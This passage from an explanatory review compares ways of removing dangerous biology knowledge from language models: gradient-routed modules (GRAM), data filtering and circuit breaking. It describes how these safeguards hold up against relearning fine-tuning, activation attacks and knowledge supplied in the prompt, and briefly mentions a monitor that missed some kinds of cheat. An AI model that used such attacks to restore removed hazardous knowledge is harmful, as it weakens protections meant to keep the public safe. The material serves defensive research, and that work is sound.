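The adapters failed for the same reason as the filter. The base model had already learned from the unlabelled text before the adapters existed, so removing them later left that knowledge in place. GRAM's modules were active while the model learned from that text and could take up part of the knowledge, as the absorption hypothesis predicts. GRAM also avoids the problem with DEMix, whose forget expert was off whenever the label was missing. However, Roland and colleagues did not measure absorption directly, and they changed the sizes of the core and the modules for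 this test.

The missing labels were chosen at random, so the labelled virology papers resembled the unlabelled ones. Shilov and colleagues also hid Spanish labels at random. A real classifier would be more likely to miss a whole type of document, such as laboratory notes that don't use the usual terms. Ward and colleagues say their routing experiments differ from earlier ones in this respect, because their monitor always missed the same kinds of cheat. In one of their environments, changing which cheats the monitor missed was enough to make routing fail. Nobody has run the equivalent test for dangerous knowledge in pre-training, and Roland and colleagues list it among their open questions.

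### How filtering holds up against heavier attacks

The strongest evidence on relearning comes from filtering pre-training data, which uses no modules. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after replacing about 8% of the pre-training documents with other text. Their relearning attack used 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, about 600 times GRAM's budget for each subject.

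| Experiment | Largest model | Tokens in the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Up to 92 million | Full recovery after masking or filtering |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion parameters | 0.5 million per subject | GRAM about as resistant as filtering |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million | Filtering still resistant |

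The experiments used different tests, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Shilov and colleagues trained until the loss returned to its old level, while O'Brien and colleagues tested the model with biology questions. A larger model trained on more text also has more to relearn. The results fit the view that relearning a filtered subject is close to learning it for the first time. If modules approximate filtering, they should offer similar protection, but no one has attacked a routed model this heavily.

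O'Brien and colleagues also found that the format of a test can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. The longest answer is correct for 46% of the original biology questions in WMDP. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. An attack that altered the filtered models' activations raised their scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on this test, so it may have improved their guessing without restoring any knowledge of biology.

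One study compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a method that changes a finished model so that harmful text produces very different internal activations. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, even though nobody was trying to restore the knowledge. The same training had no such effect on models built with filtered data. This difference matters for open-weight models because users often fine-tune them for harmless purposes.

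Training the filtered models on false biology did not add to the protection. The researchers had another language model rewrite biothreat papers with errors and added these versions to the training data. The filtered models often scored higher on the biothreat tests afterwards, possibly because the false papers still taught them which words and ideas belong together.

### Facts in the prompt

Deleting a module removes what it learned but not the model's ability to use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions from a passage in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of routed models. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using such a passage, so the two defences cover different attacks. None of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

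How much this matters depends on who controls the model. Someone who already has the right document may gain little from a model that can read it. In a forum discussion of GRAM, a reader asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models can work out missing facts. Roland and colleagues replied that a developer could flag the material as it enters the prompt, and that supplying millions of tokens of virology costs an attacker far more than using a model that already knows it. The first argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, where no one monitors the prompts, and the second becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper.

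The same ability gives developers another way to offer different levels of access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one model on filtered data and letting only trusted users connect it to a library of restricted documents. This needs no modules, but the model would have to look up information that a GRAM model with its module on already has in its weights. Which works better probably depends on whether the task needs a few facts or extensive background knowledge.

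### Shared skills and later training

Some knowledge can't be cleanly confined to a module because other subjects depend on it. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology with masks also reduced the model's performance in medicine, chemistry and environmental science to that of an ordinary model trained with 62% of the computation. Part of that loss is unavoidable, since even the model trained with the weak filter, which kept every article on those subjects, only matched an ordinary model trained with 93% of the computation.

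*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the number of training steps that used selective masking, which produced models that separated the forget and retain subjects to different degrees. Unlearning damaged the retain subjects more in models that represented the two more similarly. Masking might therefore reduce the damage from later unlearning even if the developer never deletes the module. It can't help where a harmful task and a useful one need the same facts.

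Researchers have mostly judged both routing methods by loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but two models with the same average loss can differ on the few facts that matter most for a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give useful scores on WMDP. The GRAM researchers, whose largest model had 5 billion parameters, also relied on loss.

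A commercial model goes through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training, and nobody knows how these stages affect a module. If the module is on during them, the core could pick up some of the module's knowledge, or useful skills could come to depend on the module. If it is off, the core may never learn to work with it, which would make the version for trusted users worse. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning as an open problem. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.
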